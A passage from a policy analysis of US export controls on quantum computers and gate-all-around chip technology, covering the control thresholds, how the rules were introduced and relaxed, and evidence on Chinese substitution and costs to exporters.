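A larger problem is that the abrupt steps between rows can give two almost identical machines different legal status. The error-rate threshold jumps tenfold between 99 and 100 qubits, so a company could design a 99-qubit product to avoid licensing without giving up much performance. Error rates can also change after delivery. If a 120-qubit machine leaves the factory with errors of 0.11 percent and better calibration brings them down to 0.09 percent, it becomes a controlled item in the customer's laboratory. The seller may need a license for later upgrades or for the next machine, but the first one is already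 abroad.

The table also becomes outdated as error correction improves. If the limits come from the surface code, they reflect a method that needs many physical qubits for each logical one. Ion-trap machines can perform gates between distant qubits, so they can use codes that need fewer. Quantinuum reported in 2025 that it had encoded 48 error-corrected logical qubits in the 98 physical qubits of Helios, a machine outside the table that was designed around a threshold of two. Much of that difference came from software and theory, and a count of physical qubits does not measure it.

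The opposite risk is that the limits become too strict. If machines with several hundred good qubits become ordinary laboratory equipment, 4A906 will cover routine sales, and competitors outside the partner countries will have an incentive to supply those buyers instead. Regular reviews would reduce both risks, but the process has been slow. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reported that a control list entry for quantum computers was proposed in 2021, and that coordination among agencies and worries about harming American competitiveness had reportedly helped delay it.

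If BIS changed the numbers now without its partners' agreement, their controls would no longer match the US ones and the IEC exception would become harder to apply. As of August 2026, the table in eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the online edition of the regulations, had not changed since BIS published it.

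## What does the gate-all-around control cover, and did it come before the product?

The September 2024 rule's other main subject was the gate-all-around field-effect transistor, or GAAFET, which is replacing the FinFET in the most advanced chips. In 2022, BIS controlled software for designing gate-all-around chips. It added machines for etching them in 2023 and 2024, and the know-how for manufacturing them in September 2024. Samsung was already producing gate-all-around chips before the first of these controls took effect.

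### How the transistor differs from a FinFET

A transistor is a switch. Current runs through a strip of silicon called the channel, and the voltage on an electrode called the gate turns the current on or off. As engineers shorten the channel, the gate controls it less, and current leaks through even when the switch is off. One remedy is to wrap the gate around more of the channel. In older, flat transistors, the gate acts on the channel only from above. In a FinFET, which Intel first put into production in 2011, the channel is an upright fin and the gate covers three sides of it. In a GAAFET, the gate covers all four sides. Most versions stack several thin ribbons of silicon, called nanosheets, and surround them all with one gate.

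BIS wrote in August 2022 that the gate-all-around structure was key to making chips of the 3-nanometer generation and beyond (the number is a label, not a measurement of any part of the chip). It said the structure was 50 percent faster than "bulk" technologies, which is a vague comparison because manufacturers build most FinFETs on bulk silicon wafers too. BIS also expected the chips to tolerate radiation better, which matters for military satellites. By 2024 it was stressing artificial intelligence as well, and Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues Rule on Implementation of Export Controls on Several Advanced Technologies* (2024) describes the whole September rule as largely aimed at holding back China's AI.

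A factory makes nanosheets in roughly five steps:

1. It grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium on a wafer.
2. It cuts down through the layers to leave narrow walls.
3. It builds a temporary gate across each wall, trims the exposed ends of the silicon-germanium layers from the side, fills the notches with insulator and adds the electrical contacts.
4. It removes the temporary gate and etches away the rest of the silicon-germanium from the side, which leaves the silicon sheets hanging between the contacts.
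5. It fills the space around each sheet with a thin insulator and the metal of the permanent gate.

The main new step is sideways etching. Conventional plasma etching cuts straight down, which is enough to carve a fin. To free a nanosheet, a machine has to remove the material underneath without eating into the sheet. Engineers measure this as *selectivity*, the ratio of the speeds at which the machine removes the two materials.

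If the sheets are 30 nanometers wide and 5 nanometers thick, the machine must etch 15 nanometers inward from each side. If it removes silicon-germanium 100 times as fast as silicon, each exposed silicon surface loses at most about 0.15 nanometers, less than the width of an atom. If it removes silicon-germanium only ten times as fast, each surface could lose 1.5 nanometers, which would thin the edges of the sheet by more than half.

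### Design software, 2022

Chip design software turns an engineer's description of what a chip should do into a layout that a factory can print. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA dominate the market. BIS controls such software for gate-all-around chips under entry 3D006, a section 1758 control that it adopted through Wassenaar and that took effect on October 14, 2022.

The entry covers software "specially designed" for developing chips with any GAAFET structure. The software must also either carry a design from a functional description to a finished layout or optimize the design's power use or timing. Exporters need a license to send it to China but not to most allies.

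Checking whether this entry covers a piece of software is harder for an exporter than counting qubits. BIS acknowledged that vendors don't usually divide their tools by type of transistor. The same package may lay out both FinFET and gate-all-around chips, and the details of a particular factory's transistors come in a separate *process design kit* from the factory. BIS applied the control whether or not the vendor ships the software with such a kit. It admitted that the "specially designed" test could be hard to apply and asked companies which features made a tool particularly suited to GAAFET circuits. BIS had, in effect, agreed on the control with other governments before it knew exactly how to identify the software it covered.

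### Etching machines: controlled, released and controlled again

The United States controlled plasma etching machines long before anyone needed them for nanosheets. According to BIS's *Notice of Foreign Availability Assessment* (2014), the old entry, 3B001.c, covered machines that could produce features of 65 nanometers or less and etch with no more than 10 percent variation across a wafer. By 2014 that standard was easy to meet, since Intel was starting to sell 14-nanometer chips.

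In July 2014 SEMI, a trade association for chipmaking suppliers, told BIS that Chinese companies were making comparable machines in quantities large enough to make the control ineffective. BIS opened an assessment in September and gave the public 15 days to comment. It asked for the names of Chinese models, production and sales figures, test results on any machines that had reached the United States, and estimates of what the control was costing American firms.

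BIS staff then visited a Chinese toolmaker and chip factory, and those visits decided the case. BIS did not name the toolmaker, but industry observers generally believe it was AMEC, a Shanghai company. In February 2015, BIS published its finding in the Federal Register that the machines met all four tests of foreign availability.

The United States could not remove the entry from the Wassenaar list alone, so BIS relaxed the control in stages. It sent the State Department a proposal for Wassenaar to drop the entry. Meanwhile, BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015) opened a license exception for civilian buyers that covered the machines and the related software and know-how. Wassenaar members agreed to the removal in December 2015, and BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) deleted the entry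 in September 2016. The need for consensus can therefore delay the removal of an outdated control as well as the adoption of a new one. This removal took 26 months from SEMI's petition, even though the evidence supported it and the industry wanted it.

By 2023 the leading chipmakers needed atomically precise machines, which Gonzalez and Koren note only Wassenaar members supplied. That October, BIS restored controls on dry etching, effective in November, and based the limits on what the new transistors require. One paragraph covers machines that etch in all directions and remove silicon-germanium at least 100 times as fast as silicon. Another covers machines that etch downward with very fine control, with features such as gas valves that switch in under 300 milliseconds. Japan, home of the toolmaker Tokyo Electron, had adopted matching controls in July 2023.

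At first the American requirement applied to exports to China, Macau and other countries under US arms embargoes. The September 2024 rule extended it to every destination, subject to the exception for countries with equivalent controls. The extension also affected older kinds of chip, because a factory with no plans to make nanosheets may still need a controlled machine. BIS explained that FinFET manufacturers also use precise downward etching to make fins taller and straighter and to form the contacts between layers.

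The new limits should last longer than the old one. A 65-nanometer feature became ordinary as the industry moved to smaller dimensions. Building nanosheets physically requires high selectivity between silicon and silicon-germanium, so a limit based on that selectivity will keep covering the relevant machines. But it can't stop a Chinese company from learning to build such a machine, and if one does, SEMI or its members could file the same kind of petition again.

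### Manufacturing know-how, September 2024

Entry 3E905 covers technology for developing or producing chips that use GAAFET structures. It applies to process technology for use in a wafer factory and expressly includes *process recipes*, the conditions and settings for a particular step. A recipe for freeing the nanosheets, for example, might specify the gases, their pressure, the temperature and the duration. Companies with identical machines can get very different results, so a tested recipe may save a competitor months of experiments.

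BIS left several related things out of the entry:

- the physical layout of a chip, and the software and know-how for producing that layout
- process design kits, unless they contain libraries for certain chips that BIS already controls
- information for qualifying or maintaining a factory's machines
- vertical gate-all-around structures, such as those in 3D NAND

3D NAND is the flash memory in phones and solid-state drives. Its cells have a gate wrapped around an upright column of silicon, so they fit a literal description of a gate-all-around transistor. Samsung has made this memory in volume since 2013, and China's YMTC also makes it. BIS wrote that it had never intended to cover this architecture. Without the exclusion, a control on leading logic chips would also have applied to a mature memory technology that China already had.

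3E905 controls the know-how for manufacturing gate-all-around chips but excludes their layouts. A Chinese company that orders such a chip from a foreign factory can therefore receive the layout without the manufacturing recipe, though other entries may still require a license for the design software or the finished chip. 3E905 also covers only what is specific to gate-all-around structures. Much of the manufacturing, including most of the wiring, resembles that of a FinFET chip and falls under older entries.

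Unlike the quantum computer entry, 3E905 has no numerical threshold, so it applies to GAAFETs of any size, speed or density. Officials don't have to predict which dimension will matter, and manufacturers always know whether they are building a gate-all-around transistor. The drawback is that the entry would still apply after the technology became common. If BIS had controlled FinFET know-how this way in 2011, the entry would now cover processes for making chips in ordinary phones and cars.

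### The controls against the production dates

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2022 | Samsung announces production of 3-nanometer gate-all-around chips |
| October 2022 | The control on design software takes effect |
| July 2023 | The analysis firm TechInsights finds a Samsung gate-all-around chip in a bitcoin-mining machine from MicroBT, a Chinese company |
| November 2023 | The new controls on etching machines take effect for China |
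| July 2024 | Samsung starts selling a smartwatch with a gate-all-around processor |
| September 2024 | BIS controls manufacturing know-how and extends the etching controls worldwide |
| October 2025 | Intel announces that its first gate-all-around processors for personal computers are in production |
| Late 2025 | TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, begins volume production of gate-all-around chips |

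**Design software** was probably already commercial. BIS noted that such software had already helped engineers design a first gate-all-around test chip with a complete system on it. By October 2022 Samsung had started production, and its customers were using commercial tools to design for the process. Some doubt remains because there were few such customers and vendors did not sell a separate "GAAFET edition" with sales that could be counted. Treating the software as commercial would lower the maximum number of pre-commercial controls among BIS's 47 from nine to eight.

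**Etching machines** were clearly on the market by the time BIS controlled them, and chipmakers were preparing to buy many more. The American company Applied Materials introduced a highly selective etching machine in 2016, and its competitor Lam Research announced three more products for selective etching in February 2022.

**Manufacturing know-how** is harder to classify as commercial or pre-commercial, because chipmakers rarely sell it as a product. Judged by the chips it produces, it was already commercial, since a watch containing one was on sale in the summer of 2024. But the control came early in the technology's commercial life. It took effect about 26 months after Samsung announced production and more than a year before TSMC reached volume production. Intel had not yet sold a gate-all-around chip. Two days before the rule took effect, Intel said it would skip its first planned gate-all-around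 process for its coming desktop processors and concentrate on the next one.

The date of the first sale may matter less for this kind of know-how than for a machine. A buyer can cut open a Samsung chip and photograph its nanosheets with an electron microscope, as TechInsights did. The image shows what Samsung built, but not the process settings that let it make billions of working transistors. A control can therefore still protect those settings after the chip goes on sale, but it can do much less once the holder has published or lost them.

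### Why a few companies are easier to control than many laboratories

In 2024 three companies, Samsung, Intel and TSMC, were preparing or running most of the world's advanced gate-all-around production. A few others held important parts of the know-how. IBM, for example, had agreed in December 2022 to develop its nanosheet process with Rapidus, a new Japanese chipmaker, and toolmakers worked with their customers on individual steps. Quantum computing is less concentrated, with many universities and start-ups working on it.

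Another difference is that a chipmaker wants to keep its recipes secret whether or not the law requires it, while a physicist who improves a quantum gate usually wants to publish. 3E905 covers the unpublished work that turned the idea of stacked nanosheets into a manufacturing process. It could never have covered the basic idea, which IBM and its partners described at a public conference in 2017, long before the control.

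A recipe is also difficult to use by itself because it depends on particular machines, the wafer's condition after earlier steps and the judgment of engineers who have run the process. A competitor may have to get hundreds of steps working together before it can make a usable chip. By contrast, an outsider who learns one quantum technique from a paper may be able to test it on equipment already in the laboratory.

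BIS's rules on foreign staff in gate-all-around work rely partly on the chip companies' own security, which sometimes fails. In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people with taking secrets about TSMC's 2-nanometer process. They alleged that one, a former TSMC engineer who had joined Tokyo Electron, wanted the data to help the toolmaker's etching machines qualify for TSMC's production line. TSMC spotted the unusual access itself. A university that shares its results openly would have had little reason to look for it. The case also points to a limit of 3E905, which does not apply to information for qualifying machines, though companies can protect it as a trade secret.

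American jurisdiction also limits the control. Samsung and TSMC developed their processes mainly in South Korea and Taiwan, and the EAR do not automatically cover a recipe that a foreign company develops in its own factory. The control applies most directly to Intel, IBM and the American toolmakers. For technology outside its jurisdiction, Washington depends on Korean and Taiwanese law and on Samsung's and TSMC's reluctance to help a competitor. General Order No. 6 lets existing American collaborations with Samsung and TSMC continue.

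### Design software as a bargaining chip in 2025

On May 23, 2025, during a trade dispute with China, BIS began sending letters to the main American suppliers of chip-design software. The letters required a license to supply design software and related technology to customers in China. They covered far more than the gate-all-around tools in 3D006, including ordinary tools that had not needed a license before. Because BIS can impose a license requirement by notifying individual companies, it did not have to write a rule, ask for comments or consult Wassenaar.

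BIS withdrew the letters on July 2, less than six weeks later, as part of a trade arrangement in which China agreed to ease its restrictions on rare-earth exports. Suppliers could again sell most of their tools to Chinese customers. 3D006 remained in force, so software specially designed for gate-all-around chips still needed a license. In October 2025 President Trump threatened new controls on all critical software, then dropped the threat after another truce with China.

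The episode shows how quickly BIS can restrict a product when a few American companies dominate its supply. It also weakens the signal that such a restriction sends. A Chinese chip designer that lost access to its tools for six weeks has good reason to invest in domestic alternatives, even though the restriction ended. The 2022 control gave it less reason, because that control affected only the most advanced designs.

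### The November 2026 chip rule

In its summary of the November 2026 interim final rule, BIS announces no change to the control entries for gate-all-around know-how, etching machines or design software. But the rule's new duties for chip factories and packaging companies affect who can order a gate-all-around chip.

Under rules from January 2025, factories and packagers must presume that certain advanced logic chips are restricted AI chips for data centers unless they can show otherwise. As 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, explains, the presumption applies to logic chips of the 16/14-nanometer generation or below. Every current gate-all-around logic process falls well within that range. A factory could overcome the presumption in three ways:

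- the chip's designer had approved or authorized status
- the factory verified the chip itself
- an approved packaging company confirmed that the chip had fewer transistors than a set limit, normally 30 billion

Smaller designers without approved status relied on the second and third routes. The new rule closes both to designers that are based, or whose ultimate parent company is based, in China, Russia or another listed country of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) likewise says the change narrows designers' options depending on their location or their parent's headquarters.

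이 says the aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up a front company in Southeast Asia, dividing an AI processor into chips below the transistor limit and ordering them from a Korean or Taiwanese factory. Samsung's contract chip business could lose some orders because of the change. It could also hurt Korean packagers, since six of the 24 approved packaging companies are Korean, including Samsung.

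Suppose a small company in Malaysia designs a phone processor with 20 billion transistors for Samsung's gate-all-around process. Before November 2026, Samsung could ship the chip without a separate license if an approved packager confirmed the transistor count. Now Samsung needs a license unless the designer has approved or authorized status. The same applies to older FinFET processes covered by the presumption, because the rule treats both kinds of transistor alike.

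## What have the quantum and gate-all-around controls done so far?

The clearest change in China is in dilution refrigerators, which cool superconducting quantum processors almost to absolute zero. China had no domestic manufacturer in 2021 and at least ten by 2025. But some of the most important manufacturers were already in production before the September 2024 rule, so the rule didn't start this growth. The effect on gate-all-around chips is even harder to isolate, because China already couldn't buy the most advanced lithography machines. In the countries that imposed the controls, companies and universities have objected to paperwork and uncertainty but have published few figures.

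### Refrigerators

Three European companies, Bluefors, Oxford Instruments and Leiden Cryogenics, once held about 70 percent of the world market for dilution refrigerators, according to *China's Quantum Supply Chain*, an article on Marin Ivezic's website PostQuantum. The national security website War on the Rocks calls these refrigerators the most critical bottleneck for superconducting quantum computers. The refrigerators looked like a good target for export controls because they had so few suppliers, all in allied countries.

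Chinese companies had years of warning of the 2024 controls. BIS named quantum computing as a candidate for control in 2018, and from 2021 it put Chinese quantum organizations on its Entity List. Exporters need a license to send a listed organization almost anything of American origin, and BIS usually refuses to grant one. The table lists these restrictions alongside the refrigerators that Chinese companies were developing, with dates mostly from PostQuantum.

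| Date | Restriction | Chinese refrigerators |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | BIS asks for advice on controlling quantum computing | The parent group of CSSC Pengli, a maker of cooling systems for MRI scanners, approves a quantum project |
| November 2021 | Three quantum organizations, including QuantumCTek, join the Entity List | |
| Mid-2023 | | Deliveries of QuantumCTek's ez-Q begin (450 microwatts of cooling at 0.1 K) |
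| February 2024 | France adopts quantum controls | QuantumCTek announces mass production |
| April and May 2024 | Britain adopts controls; 22 more quantum organizations join the Entity List | |
| June 2024 | | Origin Quantum opens a production line (its SL1000 provides 1,000 microwatts) |
| September 2024 | The American rule takes effect | |
| January 2025 | A US ban on investment in Chinese quantum computing takes effect | |
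| March 2025 | Seven supply-chain companies join the Entity List | |
| December 2025 | | CASQI, a Beijing start-up, reports 2,000 microwatts at 0.102 K |

The ez-Q reached customers more than a year before the American rule. Origin Quantum's production line is better evidence about the rule because the SL1000 exceeds the 600-microwatt limit. The line opened three months before BIS required licenses for American refrigerators of that power.

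Some accounts are unclear about this order of events. The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy* (2026) summarizes an analysis by Dongyoun Cho and Maria Shagina of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a British think tank. According to the summary, QuantumCTek and a partner had begun factory production "within two years" of the initial controls. That production could have been a response to QuantumCTek's Entity Listing in 2021, but not to a rule issued after it had begun. ChinaTalk's *The Quantum Industrial Base*, a podcast episode, similarly says restrictions helped China go from having no cryogenic suppliers to having more than the rest of the world combined in two years.

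Earlier restrictions probably helped Chinese manufacturers find customers. CSSC Pengli's founder, Chen Jie, said in June 2023 that orders were flooding in after the United States added the company to the Entity List, because Chinese customers could no longer buy American cryogenic equipment. Scikro, which had distributed imported Bluefors refrigerators, switched to Chinese ones. Revenue at Liangyi Technology, another manufacturer, rose 177 percent in 2024, to 74 million yuan (about $10 million).

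In *Export Controls Accelerate China's Quantum Supply Chain*, a 2025 commentary for the British defense think tank RUSI, Elias Huber explains why losing foreign suppliers can help local ones. A laboratory that can buy a proven Finnish machine has little reason to risk an untested Chinese one. Once it can't buy the Finnish machine, it has to work with a local manufacturer and report what goes wrong, which helps the manufacturer improve. Chinese suppliers could also repair equipment on site that might otherwise have to go back to Europe, an advantage unrelated to export controls.

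It seems unlikely that QuantumCTek deliberately kept the ez-Q below the 600-microwatt limit, though PostQuantum suggests it may have. A Chinese company selling its own refrigerator in China doesn't need an American license, and QuantumCTek was developing a 1,000-microwatt version.

The quality of the Chinese machines is less clear. CASQI's 2,000 microwatts of cooling power is roughly twice what Bluefors guarantees for its XLD1000sl, but CASQI needed four dilution units running in parallel to reach it. Vibration disturbs qubits, yet PostQuantum found no published vibration data for any Chinese model. Many of the published temperatures are for empty refrigerators, without the hundreds of cables and working chips that add heat. The Chinese models have run in laboratories for two or three years at most, compared with a decade or more for European ones.

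The refrigerators are therefore a real case of substitution, and restrictions contributed to it. Only the Entity Listings and the warnings since 2018 came early enough to start the substitution, which the 2024 rule could at most have reinforced.

### The parts China still imports

A Chinese refrigerator can still depend on foreign parts, such as the pulse tube cooler that provides its first stage of cooling. PostQuantum identifies two dominant suppliers, Sumitomo in Japan and the American company Cryomech, which Bluefors now owns. It identifies no Chinese manufacturer that matches them. The 2024 rule covers the more powerful pulse tube coolers, so it may restrict China more by controlling this part than by controlling the complete refrigerator.

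China may be able to get around the problem with Gifford-McMahon coolers, an older type common in MRI scanners. CSSC Pengli makes about 1,000 of them a year. They can reach similar temperatures, but they have a moving part at the cold end and usually vibrate more.

Parametric amplifiers are another gap. Chinese researchers have built them in the laboratory, but PostQuantum found no Chinese company selling the traveling-wave type used to read many qubits at once. There are signs of substitution here too. *Technology Controls to Contain China’s Quantum Ambitions Are Here* (Huber, 2024), published two weeks before the American rule, described a company in Hefei, a center of Chinese quantum research, that had switched to making amplifiers. It sold research groups samples at a discount, and groups that couldn't get foreign amplifiers tested them and sent feedback. Huber doesn't specify the type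 of amplifier.

Helium-3, a rare gas that every dilution refrigerator needs, is a harder problem because it comes mainly from the decay of tritium in nuclear weapons programs. PostQuantum reports that China produces almost none and that each refrigerator needs 25 to 100 liters. Its estimate of world production, less than 200 liters a year, must be far too low. Hefei Zhileng, a Chinese manufacturer, claims it can build 60 refrigerators a year, which alone would need at least 1,500 liters. There is a shortage, but the 2024 rule did not cause it and does not cover helium-3.

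The controls may have little effect on some other items. The Quantum Insider reports that Russia and China have some capacity to produce silicon-28, the purified silicon that the rule restricts. In May 2024, days after BIS put it on the Entity List, Origin Quantum announced that it could make the dense microwave connectors that China had previously bought from Japan. The development work must have started before the listing.

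Origin Quantum says that 80 percent of its 72-qubit Wukong computer is Chinese. PostQuantum thinks the other 20 percent probably includes pulse tube coolers, helium-3, amplifiers and test instruments, without which the rest of the machine would not work. MERICS (2024), a German think tank that studies China, noted that Origin Quantum had used German equipment to build its computer.

### Quantum processors

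China's best-known superconducting processors come from the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) in Hefei. In December 2024, three months after the American rule, USTC announced Zuchongzhi 3.0, which has 105 qubits and a two-qubit error rate of about 0.38 percent. Google's Willow, announced the same month, had somewhat lower error rates. USTC must have designed Zuchongzhi 3.0 and obtained most of its equipment before the rule, so the chip shows progress that was already under way when the rule was issued.

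A result from December 2025 is more informative. USTC used a 107-qubit processor to reach the error-correction milestone that Google had reported for Willow about a year earlier. Each increase in code size cut USTC's logical error rate by a factor of about 1.4, compared with about 2.1 for Google. China was still behind, but the controls had not stopped it from reaching the same milestone. The lag had not obviously grown either, since USTC's 66-qubit processor of 2021 came nearly two years after Google's Sycamore of 2019.

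Neither result shows what USTC would have done with free access to foreign equipment. It might have reached the milestone sooner or built a larger machine. A few record-breaking experiments are also a poor guide to ordinary laboratories, which may have fewer spare parts and less government support.

Chinese companies have begun selling quantum computers abroad. MERICS's *China starts exporting quantum computers as its systems become more competitive* reports that QuantumCTek sold a 25-qubit superconducting machine to an undisclosed foreign buyer and that Origin Quantum was preparing to export its smaller SL400 refrigerator. Two Italian universities received small Chinese machines in January 2025. These sales show that the companies have working products, but not that they have caught up. The American control does not cover computers as small as 25 qubits.

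Some Chinese companies are working on designs that need no dilution refrigerator. QBoson, whose machines compute with light, started building a factory in August 2025 and raised 1 billion yuan (about $145 million) in April 2026. Like quantum annealers, its machines handle only optimization problems. Guizhen Silicon Quantum released a general-purpose photonic computer in November 2025, but it has only four qubits. The controls may have made investors keener on these designs. PostQuantum notes that commercial interest grew after the 2024 restrictions, although USTC had already been doing major photonic experiments since 2020.

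### Gate-all-around chips

Chinese laboratories were making gate-all-around transistors years before the United States controlled the know-how. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences published silicon versions in 2018. In early 2025 a team at Peking University reported a version that replaced silicon with an extremely thin layer of bismuth oxyselenide. The team said it could be faster than leading silicon transistors and use less power. The team's leader had published a transistor made from the same material in 2017, so this work also began before the controls. American know-how for making silicon nanosheets would have helped little with it, because the material was different.

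In December 2025 the analysis firm TechInsights examined Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor and found that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, had made it with an improved version of its 7-nanometer process, which uses FinFETs rather than gate-all-around transistors. By then Samsung had been producing gate-all-around chips for more than three years. Taiwanese media reported in 2025 that Huawei was designing a 3-nanometer gate-all-around chip and hoped to finish the design in 2026, but neither a finished design nor a laboratory device would show that SMIC could manufacture the chip.

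The remaining gap is large, but the 2024 control on manufacturing know-how probably explains little of it. China has never been able to buy the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that other chipmakers use for their most advanced chips. SMIC has been on the Entity List since December 2020, and broad American controls on chipmaking equipment followed in October 2022. The companies that own the know-how also did not want to give it to a competitor. Finding the effect of the 2024 control would require looking at narrower events, such as a joint project a company canceled or a Chinese engineer it could not hire.

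### What the controls cost exporters

In the 2024 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security estimates that an ordinary license application takes 29.6 minutes to file. If all 800 extra filings it expected were ordinary applications, they would take about 395 hours in total, or roughly ten weeks of work for one person. That is a small burden, but it includes only the time spent on the form, not the engineering work of classifying a product, the wait for an answer or any lost sales.

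Small companies may find these other costs hard to bear. Huber points out that quantum start-ups often lack lawyers with export expertise and have less money to survive a delay. Agencies often have to analyze how a new rule will affect small businesses, but BIS was exempt because it issued this one without advance notice, and it did not prepare an analysis.

According to Reuters, BIS handled about 38,000 license applications of all kinds in fiscal year 2023, averaging 38 days each. Another 800 would add only about 2 percent. But the wait depends on how well the whole agency is working, and Reuters reported in August 2025 that turmoil at BIS had stalled thousands of applications. A quantum company could therefore have faced a serious delay that had little to do with the 2024 rule's own paperwork. The reported totals don't show how many of the stalled applications were for quantum or gate-all-around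 items.

Evidence on lost sales is also thin. The Quantum Insider describes one case in which Britain refused Oxford Instruments a license to supply the Beijing Academy of Quantum Information Sciences. Oxford Instruments lost the business, and the academy reportedly obtained refrigerators from Bluefors instead, before Finland had fully implemented its own controls.

The EU's common list makes a repeat less likely, but customers can now turn to Chinese suppliers. PostQuantum estimates the world market for dilution refrigerators at $200 million to $320 million in 2025. Liangyi's 2024 revenue of about $10 million was equivalent to 3 to 5 percent of that. Some of this money might once have gone to European manufacturers, but some came from laboratories that would have bought Chinese machines anyway or could not have afforded imported ones.

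Parts suppliers may also lose sales. If Hefei Zhileng did build 60 refrigerators a year, it would need at least 60 pulse tube coolers. An American supplier would need a license to sell it the more powerful models, and BIS reviews such applications with a presumption of denial.

The controls also affect customers in countries that they do not target. A Malaysian university, for example, is not in the group of allies whose applications BIS presumes it will approve. Choong, Mohd Shah and Yap (2025) argue in *Quantum Diplomacy within the Southeast Asia Quantum Ecosystem* that export controls widen a "quantum divide" between countries, but they give no data on refused or delayed equipment. Their survey of Malaysia lists only one university working on quantum computing hardware, so the immediate effect there is probably small, though it could grow as the country tries to build an industry.

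### Hiring and research

Before the rule, some experts expected the main harm to fall on American research. The Washington think tank CNAS predicted in 2023 that early controls on quantum technology would probably do more harm than good, because they could slow innovation and handicap American companies. Quantum research is highly international. According to Huber, about half of the quantum publications from American institutions have foreign co-authors.

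BIS tried to avoid this harm with its general license for foreign quantum staff. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) quoted Kevin Wolf, an export lawyer and former head of BIS's export administration branch, who called the license a sophisticated way "to not harm U.S. and allied companies". AIP also noted that the license has limits, for example when the person's employer is headquartered in a country of concern.

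Universities accepted the compromise but were wary of what might follow. In *Response to Interim Final Rule* (2024), written for more than 220 research institutions, COGR thanked BIS for trying to limit the burden but said the rule complicated deemed-export compliance. COGR opposed a separate licensing policy for foreign quantum researchers, which it said would "unnecessarily muddy" the process, and asked BIS to preserve the fundamental research exclusion. The letter did not estimate how many researchers or projects the rule affected.

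The Quantum Economic Development Consortium, an association of American quantum companies and laboratories, also answered questions from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) about what would happen if the general license ended. Because BIS has not adopted that stricter policy, such answers can show what employers feared but not the effects of the 2024 rule.

The comments neither confirm nor refute CNAS's prediction. BIS adopted a milder policy for foreign staff than CNAS might have feared, and some harm would be hard to see. For example, a Chinese physicist might never have applied for an American job because the rules looked uncertain.

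### European companies ask for faster licenses

Ivezic (2026) reports in *Quantum Export Controls* that the European Quantum Industry Consortium (QuIC) asked in October 2026 for faster licensing under the EU's quantum controls. Its requests included adding South Korea to EU001, a general authorization that lets European companies export most listed items to certain countries without applying for individual licenses. Ivezic objects that QuIC's paper gives no data on how long licenses take.

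This is a serious objection to the general complaint about speed. National authorities issue licenses in the EU, so a company in Finland may wait a much longer or shorter time than one in France. Unless the EU knows the typical wait in each country and how many applications take unusually long, it can't tell whether it needs new rules or whether one or two authorities need more staff. QuIC's members could supply much of this information from their own records, with customers' names removed.

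The South Korean request depends less on such data. EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* lists the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland among the countries that EU001 covers, but not South Korea. Nguyen (2025) writes that South Korea has imposed quantum controls similar to those in Europe and North America. If South Korea enforces them well, a refrigerator sent there is less likely to be passed on to China. An individual license would then add little security, even if it arrived quickly. The EU would still need to compare the two sets of controls item by item, because South Korea might restrict finished computers but not all the parts.

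### Why it is hard to identify the cause

If a laboratory in Hefei bought a Chinese refrigerator in 2025, the purchase alone would not be enough to show why. The 2024 rule might have prevented the laboratory from buying an American one, but so might its place on the Entity List. The laboratory might also have preferred a local repair service, received a government grant or expected foreign supplies to stop later.

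Chinese government funding makes the controls' effects particularly hard to isolate. *Understanding China's Quest for Quantum Advancement*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes more than 20 years of steady Chinese investment in the basic science behind quantum technology. In March 2024, six months before the American rule, China's government announced a program to speed up quantum start-ups. Three regional funds launched in December 2025 each aim to raise 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion) for quantum technology and other strategic fields. Some of this spending may be a response to American restrictions, which would make it partly an effect of the controls rather than a separate cause.

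Subsidies also hide the costs of export controls in the United States. In May 2026 the American government proposed investing $2 billion in nine quantum companies. If those companies grow, their accounts won't show how much they would have earned without the controls.

Nobody can observe how Chinese suppliers would have done without the controls, but comparing different products offers a partial substitute. The 2024 rule did not add lasers to the control list, yet Chinese laser companies also did well. Shanghai-based Precilaser has sold nearly 100 laser units to Harvard. This suggests that Chinese suppliers could become competitive without a specific control on their product to protect them, although the Entity List restricted some of their Chinese customers' purchases from the United States. Lasers also have many uses outside quantum computing, so they are an imperfect comparison for refrigerators.

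Estimates of the effects of other American controls depend heavily on the method used. PostQuantum cites a 2025 article in the *Chinese Political Science Review* that found American sanctions to be "positively correlated" with the development of China's semiconductor industry. This correlation could arise because sanctions encouraged development, because the United States targeted industries that were already growing fast, or because Chinese subsidies rose at the same time.

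Economists led by Matteo Crosignani of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York used a stronger design in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024). They compared American companies that supplied Chinese firms hit by export controls with similar companies that did not, before and after the controls. The affected suppliers' share prices fell about 2.5 percent relative to what market movements would predict, a combined loss of about $130 billion in market value. Their bank borrowing, profits and employment also fell, and they did not quickly find new customers elsewhere. The study estimates losses to American suppliers, mostly large listed companies in established industries. It doesn't measure the controls' effect on Chinese technology, and its figures may not apply to quantum start-ups with few Chinese customers.

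Two years is also short compared with the time it takes to develop this equipment. Huber predicted in 2024 that the restrictions would disrupt leading Chinese laboratories at first but would not preserve an American lead for more than about a decade. The evidence so far fits both parts of that prediction, but it would also fit a much longer delay that has not yet appeared in published results.

Better data could narrow the uncertainty considerably. BIS knows how many applications it has received for each new entry, how long they took and how many it refused. It should also have received at least two rounds of the annual reports on foreign quantum staff. Publishing totals would protect individuals' identities and still show whether the rule changed hiring.

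The most useful evidence from China would be laboratories' purchasing records going back to about 2018. Researchers could compare purchases of refrigerators just above the 600-microwatt limit with purchases of those just below it, and compare laboratories on the Entity List with similar unlisted ones. If unlisted laboratories bought far fewer foreign refrigerators above the limit after September 2024 but about as many below it, the rule would be the likely cause. Records of breakdowns and idle time would show whether the Chinese replacements had slowed the research.

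## What happened to older controls on optical, neural and systolic computers?

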